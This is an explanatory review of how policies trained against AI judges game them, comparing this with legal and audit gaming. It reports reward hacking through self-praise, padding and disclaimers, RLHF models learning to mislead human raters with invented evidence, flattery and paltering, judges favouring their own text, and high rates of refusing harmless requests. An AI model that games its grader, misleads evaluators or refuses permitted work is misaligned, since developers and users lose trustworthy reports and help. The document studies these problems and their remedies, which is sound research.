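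Reviewers also need some distance from the assumptions of the people they review. Appeal judges could correct trial judges who trusted company procedures too readily, but they increasingly trusted those procedures themselves. Some trial judges did ask how an employer had used its policy. In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), a company refused to promote a woman whose husband also worked there, citing its rule against employing relatives. The court ruled for her, finding that the company had often ignored the rule for men whose wives worked there, had not mentioned it to her until she complained, and would not have broken it by promoting her.

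## What training against a learned judge discovers

Lenient court rulings spread because lawyers cite them, but an AI judge's mistakes can spread without anyone noticing. If the judge overrates certain kinds of answers, training teaches the policy to write more of them.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write an AI judge's score as a sum:

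score = true quality + bias + noise.

True quality is how well the answer does what the task calls for. Bias covers whatever the judge rewards for no good reason, such as length, flattery or a claim that the answer is complete. Noise is error that follows no pattern. Reward hacking occurs when training keeps raising the average bias while average true quality stalls or falls. A developer normally sees only the total score, which rises whether the policy is improving or exploiting the judge.

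An employer's lawyer has to think of an argument before using it, but a policy can find a way to raise its score by chance, without any intention to deceive. Suppose it writes eight equally good answers to a medical question, and two of them end by telling the reader how thorough they are. The judge scores those two 0.7 and the other six 0.5. The average is 0.55, so an algorithm that favours above-average answers will make self-praise slightly more likely next time. If each round of training raises the odds of self-praise by a tenth, a habit that starts in 1% of answers will appear in half of them after about 48 rounds. The algorithm uses only the scores, so it strengthens self-praise in the same way as a useful habit, such as mentioning a drug interaction.

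### How far a reward model can be trusted

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the quality of answers changes as selection by a reward model's score gets stronger. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people. The large model chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and smaller reward models were trained to imitate its choices. They then selected answers by a small model's score, the proxy reward, and checked them against the large model's score, the reference reward.

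In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. As n grows, the chosen answers move further from what the policy would normally write. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, puts this distance at log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the divergence, the reference reward follows

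d(a − bd),

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. Roughly speaking, a reflects the early gain from choosing better answers, and b reflects how quickly the proxy's errors eat into that gain.

With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the reference reward peaks at d = 2.5 and falls back to zero at d = 5.

| Answers to choose from | d | Reference reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
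| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 5.00 | 0 |

The first ten answers bring more than 70% of the possible gain. Beyond about 1,400, adding more answers makes the result worse, even though the proxy reward keeps rising. Best-of-n selection would rarely undo all of its gains, because that would take a choice among 200 billion answers. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself and can move it much further from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that with this method the reference reward follows a slightly different curve, d(a − b log d), which also rises and then falls.

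Noise alone would not explain the fall in the reference reward. Suppose the proxy reward is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and the noise has half the variance of quality. An answer that scores 3 points above average is then only about 2 points better than average. High scores overstate quality, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues point out that the reference reward could not decline if this were the only kind of error. Some of the proxy's errors must matter more as selection gets stronger, as a bias towards answers that praise themselves would.

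The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using at most 1,000 answers per question, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training comparisons improved the results. The gap between proxy and reference reward was almost the same for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, so the more capable policy did not exploit the judge more, but both policies were small by current standards. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

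Collecting more human judgments makes a reward model safer to train against, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the achievable gain in quality. The limit grows roughly with the square root of either the divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, so the developer can allow about twice as much divergence, but the best achievable gain rises by only about 41%. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted curve fitted very well, although a plain logarithm fitted nearly as well in some of them.

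Gao et al. and Aouad et al. both used a reward model as the reference. Any feature that both the proxy and the reference wrongly reward would count as quality in their results. Researchers need human ratings to find out whether such a feature fools people too.

### Raters who accept wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, did this for policies that answered questions about long stories or wrote computer programs. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Reward models scored the story answers. The researchers had too few ratings to train a reward model for the programs, so they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests that imitated how raters checked them.

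Only the researchers knew the right answers. The raters were thirty-five freelancers, who had three minutes to judge each story answer, and ten students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and source of the training score | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training | Rise in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
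| Story questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

The answers hardly became more accurate after training, but the policies gave more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the tests raters wrote. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the raters' mistakes, since the raters spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs than on the original policy's.

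Later work has weakened this evidence considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the software for the story experiments had cut most of the story text, leaving too little for the policy to have worked out the answer in about 86% to 88% of the examples. The reward models were given none of the story, so they could judge an argument only by how it sounded.

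The critique repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer policy and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When the researchers kept the newer policy but removed the text again, accuracy stayed near chance, yet the hacking did not return. The original result therefore seems to depend on details of the setup as well as on the missing text.

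Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, because real raters often can't check everything either. Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human ratings. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short, but nobody has rerun that experiment with the full problems. The remaining evidence supports the narrower claim that training can reward persuasion when the policy can't find the right answer and the judge can't check it. That judge is in a similar position to an auditor who would see only the adviser's memo and never the lease.

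Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general risk, and note that it has already appeared in products trained on user feedback. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. It also cites research in which human evaluators tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs.

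*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured misleading language before and after training on human feedback. After training, more than 80% of answers received the highest satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a test set about marketplaces, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering. Paltering means misleading people with statements that are literally true, as an accurate memo can do by leaving out inconvenient clauses.

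### A bias planted on purpose

Real judges have several biases, and nobody can observe true quality directly. When scores rise, a researcher therefore can't easily tell which bias the policy has found, or when. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by planting a single known bias.

Qwen3.5-27B scored answers against a rubric in the usual way, which gave a "clean" score. The same model also checked, as a separate task, only whether an answer had a chosen feature, and the answer earned a bonus of 0.5 if it did. A much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, trained on the sum of the clean score and the bonus. Recording the two separately made it possible to see whether a rising total came from better answers or from the bonus.

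The chosen feature was a set of particular words, a phrase of blessing, praise for the answer itself, or a specific layout. Wang and colleagues tried each feature on VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and on HealthBench, which contains health questions. The policy hacked the reward in six of the eight combinations. It did not learn to use blessings on VerInstruct or the layout on HealthBench, perhaps because these features were too rare there for it to discover them in time.

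The researchers dated the start of the hacking to the first training step at which the total had diverged from the clean score and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. They repeated this with twelve pairs of thresholds and took the most frequent result.

| Tasks | Rewarded feature | Step at which hacking began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing | 68 | 1.02 |
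| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Layout | 301 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers, and a ratio below 1 means it was more common in poor ones. For example, if 20% of good answers and 32% of poor ones contained self-praise, the ratio would be 0.53.

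Within each collection, hacking began earlier when the odds ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the clean score reinforces both good work and any feature that accompanies it, so the feature spreads too. Self-praise started at a disadvantage because it was more common in poor answers. There were only six runs, but the pattern also held with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. Grievance procedures may have gained influence over American judges in a similar way, if they were at first a fairly good sign that an employer took discrimination seriously.

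Once the policy found a feature, the feature spread faster if it was easier to produce. When the researchers asked the untrained policy to use each feature, it produced the layout 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. During training, the layout spread much more slowly than the others, and a larger bonus made little difference.

The hacking also damaged performance on separate tests of the skill that the training was meant to improve.

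| Training | Instruction-following score | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Clean judge | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Bonus for layout | 27.3 | no hacking |
| Bonus for blessing | no hacking | 43.2 |

On HealthBench, the policy trained with the self-praise bonus scored 11.3 points lower than the one trained cleanly, and lower than it had before training. The policies rewarded for particular words or blessings finished slightly above their starting point but missed most of the improvement that clean training produced. A judge with a moderate bias can therefore produce gaming and real improvement in the same run, which the strong form of the relocation claim doesn't allow for. On the instruction-following test, however, all three biased runs did worse than no training.

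Testing with a different judge did not always reveal the damage. On Arena-Hard, a general test in which an AI model compares pairs of answers, the policy that had learned self-praise from the instruction-following tasks scored 10.5, while the cleanly trained one scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the habits learned through hacking happened to match the second judge's preferences. A second judge, like a second auditor, is a weaker check when it shares the first one's preferences.

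The study's main limit is that the researchers planted the bias and chose its size. A bonus of 0.5 is large, since they counted any clean score above 0.5 as a success. Developers have reported self-praise, flattery and excessive length in ordinary training against AI judges, so the types of bias are realistic, but the study can't show how often an ordinary judge has a bias strong enough to cause this much harm. The clean score also came from an AI judge with biases of its own, and the study used only one small policy.

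Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent to search training records for the point where hacking began, without showing it the clean scores or the bonus. Its best version compared answers from early and late in training, detected all six cases, and dated them to within 20 steps of the reference on average. Two simpler monitors that looked at each step on its own missed three of the six. Similarly, a cluster of leases just under 90% is easier to recognise as gaming than a single lease just under 90%.

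### Persuasion by volume

A planted bias shows how training can exploit a judge's weakness. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily current models can sway people. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy, discussed it by text with a human or an AI model, and then rated their agreement again.

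The AI models shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters, who included four world champions, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with an unrelated conversation, canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

Volume seems to explain most of the advantage. The AI models replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Models held to human speed and length did no better than debaters who had practised against them. Across groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up had almost no correlation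 with the share of its claims that were wrong.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which packing answers with facts also had a larger effect than tailoring them to the person. A reward model trained on people's judgments could learn to score fact-packed answers higher and so train the policy to write them, even if nobody asked for persuasive answers.

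The participants in these experiments, though, were forming opinions rather than checking an answer against a source, and the researchers had instructed the models to persuade. The experiments therefore measure how much models can persuade people when told to, not what training against raters produces. The effect faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, but that would not protect a training process, because a rater usually has to give a verdict within minutes.

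### Needless refusals and hedges

A policy can also protect its score by doing too little. Suppose a judge deducts 10 points for answering a harmful request and 1 point for refusing a harmless one. Refusing then has the better expected score whenever the chance that the judge will classify the request as harmful is above 9%. If the penalty for a needless refusal is 4 points, the threshold rises to 29%. Unequal penalties can make a policy overcautious, much as fear of being sued can lead a doctor to order an unnecessary scan.

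Some models refuse harmless requests very often. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of harmless biology requests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. Those figures come from only twelve prompts, each repeated five times, so different prompts could change them a lot. Models from Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon refused fewer than 1% of requests in the standard version of the whole test, which also included prompts outside the harmless group. The contrast suggests that developers chose different levels of caution. A developer worried about biological weapons may accept many needless refusals in order to prevent a dangerous answer, and that kind of caution is not gaming.

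Results also depend heavily on the test. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the models it examined refused fewer than 3% of harmless prompts in several older collections, but between 15% and 45% in a newer one designed to provoke mistakes.

The study also separated the model's own refusals from requests stopped by other software. On another difficult collection of harmless prompts, Anthropic's separate filter blocked 17.4% of requests before Claude Opus 5 could finish answering, and the model itself refused a further 6.2%. Almost three-quarters of the apparent overcompliance therefore came from the filter. This distinction matters when studying learned judges because a policy's training can't explain what a separate filter does.

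The evidence on hedging is mixed. *Machine Bullshit* reports an increase in weasel words, which could be read as defensive, since a vague claim is hard to mark wrong. But *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research in which models hedged too little because they prioritised helpfulness and decisiveness. In another study it cites, models stated an average confidence of 94% regardless of the quality of their explanations. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that human raters penalise admissions of uncertainty, so training teaches models to sound sure, but it does not measure this.

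These findings are compatible if the amount of hedging depends on what the scorer rewards, in which case a model may overcomply by hedging under one judge and rarely hedge under another. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) notes that praising either caution or confident brevity can change the balance between hedged answers and confidently wrong ones, even when the questions are equally hard. Calfee and Craswell's railroad likewise took too much or too little care depending on the penalty and the chance of liability.

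### Where the comparison with law holds

Persuasion carries over from law to AI better than the other forms of gaming. An AI judge, like an auditor, may mistake a good account of the work for good work. The problem is worse in AI because persuasive arguments take less effort to produce. The anti-abuse standard in the tax shelter example still deterred clients who couldn't pay for expert documents, but a policy that has learned a winning phrase can add it to every answer with almost no effort. A standard achieves least when convincing arguments for bad answers are this easy to produce and this common.

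The corrected story experiment is a reason not to overstate this point. Once the reward model and the policy could both see the text, being right was a good way to score well, and accuracy rose by 23 points. Persuasion raises scores most when a judge lacks the evidence or the ability to check a claim, which is also when auditors in the accounting studies found it hardest to refuse a client.

Forum shopping carries over less directly, because the developer, rather than the model, normally chooses the judge. In best-of-n selection, one judge picks among many answers, whereas a firm picks among many auditors, but the arithmetic is the same. If several answers are equally good, the top-scoring one leads because of noise in the scores. A developer that picks the judge for results it intends to publish also has a conflict of interest, much like a company that hires its own auditor.

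Uncertainty probably fades faster in AI than in law, because a policy tests its judge far more often than any litigant tests a court. If the judge is consistent, large safety margins should shrink in familiar cases and persist mainly where requests are unusual or penalties are very unequal. None of these studies has tested that prediction by changing only the clarity of the judge's standard.

Capture requires influence over the judge itself. In the simplest arrangement, the judge's parameters don't change while the policy trains, so the policy can exploit how the judge scores answers but can't change it. But if a developer later retrains the judge on new human ratings, raters who have accepted the policy's persuasive but wrong answers would teach the new judge to accept them too, much as employers' procedures gradually became the courts' idea of fairness. An agent that can reach the software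 that scores it might even try to change the score directly, which would be more like tampering with court records than arguing a case.

The separation between policy and judge disappears when one model does both jobs. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek did this with its V4 model, which scores answers against a rubric and so serves as its own reward model. The paper also notes that AI judges can be overconfident and sensitive to the order in which they see the options, and that errors in how a reward reflects confidence pass into the trained policy. If the policy is also the judge, such an error could affect the next round of scores too. This could lead to capture, but the paper doesn't report that DeepSeek's model became more lenient towards itself.

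Developers have one remedy that legislatures lack. Once they notice that a judge is biased, they can replace the judge, return to an earlier copy of the policy model and train it again.

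## Whether better judges and written criteria stop the gaming of AI graders

A developer who finds a bias in a judge can switch to a more capable one or break the standard into written criteria that leave any judge less to decide. Better judges are expensive. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained policies against GPT-4o-mini and checked the results with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about twenty times as much to run. Since one training run can require verdicts on a million answers, developers often settle for a cheaper judge.

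Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested both remedies in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained every policy on written criteria and varied the quality of the judge.

### A score made of criteria

Each question in the study has its own rubric. The judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the score is

(total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all the criteria).

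Suppose the question is about anaemia in pregnancy. The rubric gives 5 points for stating that blood plasma increases more than red cells do, 3 for listing three symptoms, and 2 for advising the reader to see a doctor. An answer that does everything except list the symptoms scores 7/10, or 0.7. The judge still has some discretion over what counts as stating or advising something.

The main policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model trained on either 12,519 medical questions or 19,806 science questions. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. Mahmoud and colleagues checked both judges against a panel of three more capable models from different developers: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel took no part in training, so the policy could not learn its weaknesses. Before training, the two judges compared with the panel's majority verdict as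 follows.

| Training judge | Agreement with the panel, medicine | Agreement with the panel, science | Criteria wrongly credited, medicine | Criteria wrongly credited, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% |

### How many new credits are false

After every 25 training steps, the researchers looked for criteria that the training judge credited now but not 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject. If the training judge newly credits 100 criteria of equal weight and all three panel members reject 39 of them, the rate is 39%. A credit that even one panel member accepts doesn't count as false, so the measure probably understates the problem.

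| Field | Training judge | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | Weak | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | Strong | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | Strong | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

The starting rates are weak evidence of gaming, because the calculation selects criteria whose verdict has just changed from no to yes, and an error-prone judge produces many such changes by accident. The rise is better evidence, but it could come from either more false credits or fewer genuine ones. Suppose the policy earns 100 new credits in a period early in training, 61 genuine and 39 false. If it earns only 21 genuine credits and still gets 39 false ones in a later period of the same length, the rate rises from 39% to 65%, although false credits are no more frequent.

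On either explanation, the training score stops being a guide to quality. With the weak judge, that score kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. On HealthBench, which neither the training judge nor the panel scored, the medical policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316.

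Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that a stronger judge reduces exploitation without eliminating it. The reduction is clear, but the evidence that some exploitation remains is less clear, because ordinary mistakes by the judge would also produce a low, steady rate if the policy were not learning to exploit them.

More capable policies still exploited the weak judge. When the researchers repeated the medical experiment with that judge and larger policies of 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, the panel gave these policies higher scores. But their exploitation rates also began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

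Running the panel throughout training would be too expensive for many developers, so the study also offers a warning sign that needs no outside judge. The researchers had the policy write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then compared how likely it was to write those same answers with and without the rubric. The two likelihoods should converge as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. With the weak judge, they stopped converging or moved apart partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. A developer could use this signal to decide when to stop training. But because the method uses rubric-following answers as the ideal, it can't reveal a fault in the rubric.

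### Credit for things the answer didn't contain

GPT-5.4 described why the training judge had wrongly given credit in each of 53,447 cases, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. The examples in the table are invented.

| Mistake | Example | Share of false credits |
|---|---|---|
| Giving full credit for part of a requirement | The criterion calls for a drug's dose and its main risk, and the answer gives only the dose | 36.0% |
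| Treating something implied as stated | The criterion calls for a warning not to drive, and the answer mentions only drowsiness | 34.6% |
| Accepting a related point in place of the exact one | The criterion calls for a kidney test, and the answer recommends "regular check-ups" | 29.4% |

The grading instructions already required the judge to refuse credit if an answer missed any part of a criterion, but GPT-4o-mini still made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B. The three kinds of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions for both judges, and those proportions hardly changed during training, so the policy seems to have exploited more mistakes of the same kinds rather than finding new kinds. This is encouraging for the first remedy, using better judges, because the better judge made fewer mistakes of all three kinds. The results also show that precise criteria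 don't prevent an adjudicator from being generous.

### Better by the rubric, worse overall

The study's other main test concerned the rubric itself. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the answers of the medical policy trained with the strong judge with those of the original model on 500 prompts. The three panel models judged each pair twice, and they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric but the original model on 78.4% when they did not.

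The judges working without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

This may be because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a list or a disclaimer, and 8.6% to criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content. Rubric writers can easily list the facts a good answer should include, but they can't anticipate every way an answer might mislead.

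Training raised the share of presence criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers became nearly three times as long and contained more false claims for a patient to read, although false claims did not make up a larger proportion of answers that met more of the presence criteria.

The disclaimers look much like defensive overcompliance, as when a bank sends its customers forty pages instead of two. Answers went from meeting 25.6% of the safety-disclaimer criteria to meeting 60.4%, but the judges without the rubric rated them slightly less safe than before.

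A better judge reduced the damage even here. In a comparison of all four training runs, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science with the weak judge, and by 0.95 and 0.31 with the strong one. The balance of the rubric may matter too. Physicians wrote the HealthBench rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding faults. In 33% of the HealthBench pairs with a clear winner, the rubric favoured the trained policy while the rubric-free judges favoured the original. On the main medical test, the figure was 70%. The policy was the same in both cases, so a more balanced rubric may detect the damage better, though this doesn't show that training on one would prevent it.

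### Whether a vaguer standard would do better

In these results, written criteria bring back the gaming of text. A policy that adds a disclaimer has met the criterion exactly as written, like the firm whose lease came to 89.9%. A weak judge adds the gaming of adjudicators, because it is lenient enough to credit a policy for a warning it never gave.

The rubric-free judges detected the padding and errors that the rubric missed, but nobody had trained a policy against them, so their success doesn't show that developers should drop the criteria and let a good judge decide which answer is better. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models that gave a single overall score also worked well at first, then failed as selection against them became stronger. A policy trained for hundreds of steps to score well with the rubric-free judges might learn to exploit their weaknesses too.

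The rubric-free judges weren't applying an entirely open standard either. They were given five qualities, each with a scale, and told to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. That warning is sensible for a medical judge, but it closely describes the trained policy's main fault, which makes the contrast with the rubric harder to interpret. The three models may also share preferences that human doctors would not.

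Some evidence from training favours written criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, as cited in *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026), policies trained on rubrics outperformed policies trained on a judge's overall ratings by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. HealthBench is itself scored by rubric, which may favour rubric-trained policies. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more convincing because its questions have correct answers.

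A fairer test would train one policy on a rubric and another on a judge's overall verdict, with the same judge, questions and amount of training. Doctors would then compare the answers without knowing which policy wrote them. If the policy trained on overall verdicts gave better answers after long training, that would be evidence that a vague standard resists gaming.

### Rubrics that reward the wrong answer

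Developers rarely pay experts to write thousands of rubrics, so language models write most of them. Qin and colleagues tested how easily someone could exploit these rubrics. Each of their 169 tasks pairs a few documents with a request for a confident conclusion that the documents don't support, and the honest response is to explain why they don't.

One task requires a single percentage for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain Covid outcomes. The documents mention no trials of prevention. A rubric written by a Claude Sonnet model gave full marks on one criterion for answering "0.0%", on the reasoning that no trials meant no chance of benefit. An answer that followed the rubric scored 100 out of 100, and an honest answer scored 36.

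In the main test, Claude Opus 5 read each rubric and tried to write a high-scoring answer without regard to honesty. A rubric failed if this answer scored at least as well as the honest one and went beyond a written list of what the evidence allowed. Across eleven rubric-writing models and 150 tasks, between 8% and 26% of rubrics failed. On 45 tasks chosen because earlier rubrics had failed on them, the failure rate ranged from 36% to 98%.

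Qin and colleagues also tested those 45 tasks with one generic rubric that rewarded decisive, well-cited answers and penalised hedging. It failed 64% of the time, and the task-specific rubrics written by seven of the eleven models failed at least as often. The attacker may have learned from the detailed criteria which unsupported claim to make, much as a dishonest company can learn from a list of minimum steps how to build a cosmetic compliance programme. The other four models wrote rubrics that failed less often than the generic one, so detail doesn't always have this effect.

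Adding a sentence about handling evidence faithfully to the rubric writer's instructions lowered the failure rate for all three models tested, but the rates remained between 22% and 49%. Rubrics based on the written lists of permitted claims never failed in 45 attempts, though the model checking for dishonesty used the same lists, which makes that result less impressive. The lists also require someone to work out beforehand what an honest answer to each question would be, which is the drafting work that developers hoped a language model would save them.

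The benchmark is a stress test and involves no training. The researchers also ran a test without the attacker, in which an ordinary model wrote five answers to each of 18 hard tasks and a judge used the rubric to pick the best. In all 13 tasks with at least one honest answer, the judge picked an honest one. A flawed rubric may therefore work well for mild selection but fail when something searches harder for its weak points. Reinforcement learning falls somewhere between these two tests, and neither shows how close it comes to the attacker.

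### Repairing the criteria before training

An attacker can also help to improve a rubric. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model, the attacker, writes a bad answer that meets every criterion. A separate judge, which can't see the rubric, decides whether the answer's fault is real and serious. If it is, another model revises the rubric, and the system checks that the bad answer no longer gets full marks. For example, if a rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, the attacker might name Paris but place it in Asia. The revised rubric would then check the continent too.

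The process lasts up to seven rounds and ends early after three rounds without a revision. The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where the better one was already known. Average accuracy was 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt, 74.0% for the best competing method, and 77.1% for the repaired rubrics. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing a concrete bad answer.

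Repeated repairs here did not produce the ever longer rubric with new gaps that Weisbach would expect, at least over a few rounds. On one group of tests, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 criteria to 4.66.

Policies trained on the repaired rubrics beat those trained on the competing rubrics in 13 of 15 comparisons, sometimes by very little. For the smallest policy, the length-adjusted win rate against a reference model rose from 15.6% before training to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the best competing rubrics. For Qwen3-4B, it rose from 40.0% to 42.4%, compared with 42.2% for the best competing rubrics. The researchers call this indirect evidence about reward hacking because they didn't track whether the training score and a more trusted score diverged.

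The method needs many model calls for each rubric, but a developer makes them only once, before training. How well it protects a rubric also depends on the attacker and judge models. If the attacker never produces a particular trick, the rubric remains vulnerable to it, and if the judge marks a good answer as bad, the revised rubric will penalise good answers.

### Hiding part of the test

Rubric Dropout removes a random selection of the criteria at each training step, without changing the criteria themselves. It grades all answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. Random assignment of courts works similarly, since a plaintiff can't plan on drawing a favourable judge.

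Suppose half of the criteria drop out each time. An answer that leads its rivals by 10 points because of one criterion keeps the whole lead half of the time and loses it otherwise. An answer that leads by 1 point on each of ten criteria keeps about 5 points nearly every time. Both leads average 5 points, so dropout makes the reward for the one-criterion trick less dependable, but no smaller on average than the reward for the broader lead. This unreliability may slow the policy in learning the trick. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established result.

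They trained policies of 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters and scored them on new questions with the more expensive judge. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter medical policy's score from that judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the cheaper judge kept rising to 72%. The table shows the expensive judge's average score late in training for policies of this size.

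| Share of criteria dropped | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

The peak score during training was similar with and without dropout, especially in medicine, so the method mainly slows the later decline. With half the criteria dropped, the science policy still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The medical policy did slightly worse with about 60% of the criteria dropped than with none dropped.

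The smaller gains may be due to chance. Nearly every result comes from a single training run, and the one setting the researchers repeated gave quite different scores. A 4-billion-parameter medical policy with half the criteria dropped scored 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in the other, while the same policy with all the criteria kept scored 23.2%. A difference of one or two points in medicine is therefore weak evidence, but the seven-point gain in science is harder to dismiss.

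Rubrics often contain several criteria that reward the same thing, which weakens dropout. If three such criteria each have a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. The researchers therefore also tried grouping similar criteria and dropping each group as a unit, which improved the reported scores by another 0.8 to 2.8 points. But the largest gain comes from the repeated 4-billion-parameter setting, where the earlier pair of runs had favoured ordinary dropout.

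Dropout takes the least computation of these remedies, because the judge already checks all the criteria in one call and the developer ignores some of the verdicts. But it can't add a missing criterion, and if a rubric barely penalises false claims, scoring with a random half of its criteria won't fix that.

### Mixed panels

A judge may prefer answers written by itself or by a closely related model. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that this self-preference was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own text. This is a concern when the model being trained also serves as the judge, as DeepSeek's V4 does.

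Combining judges from different developers dilutes each judge's preference for its own answers. If one judge in three adds 0.3 to the score of its own answers, the panel's average for those answers rises by only 0.1. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all three share, such as a preference for long answers.

The judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' panel may share many of their errors. They agreed with one another on 95% to 97% of criteria. On a separate set of answers graded by medical and science experts, each model scored about 80 out of 100 on a measure of agreement with the experts. Their unanimous verdict scored about the same, so adding two more judges did not bring the panel noticeably closer to the experts. Experts also disagree among themselves, so not all of the gap from a perfect score is error.

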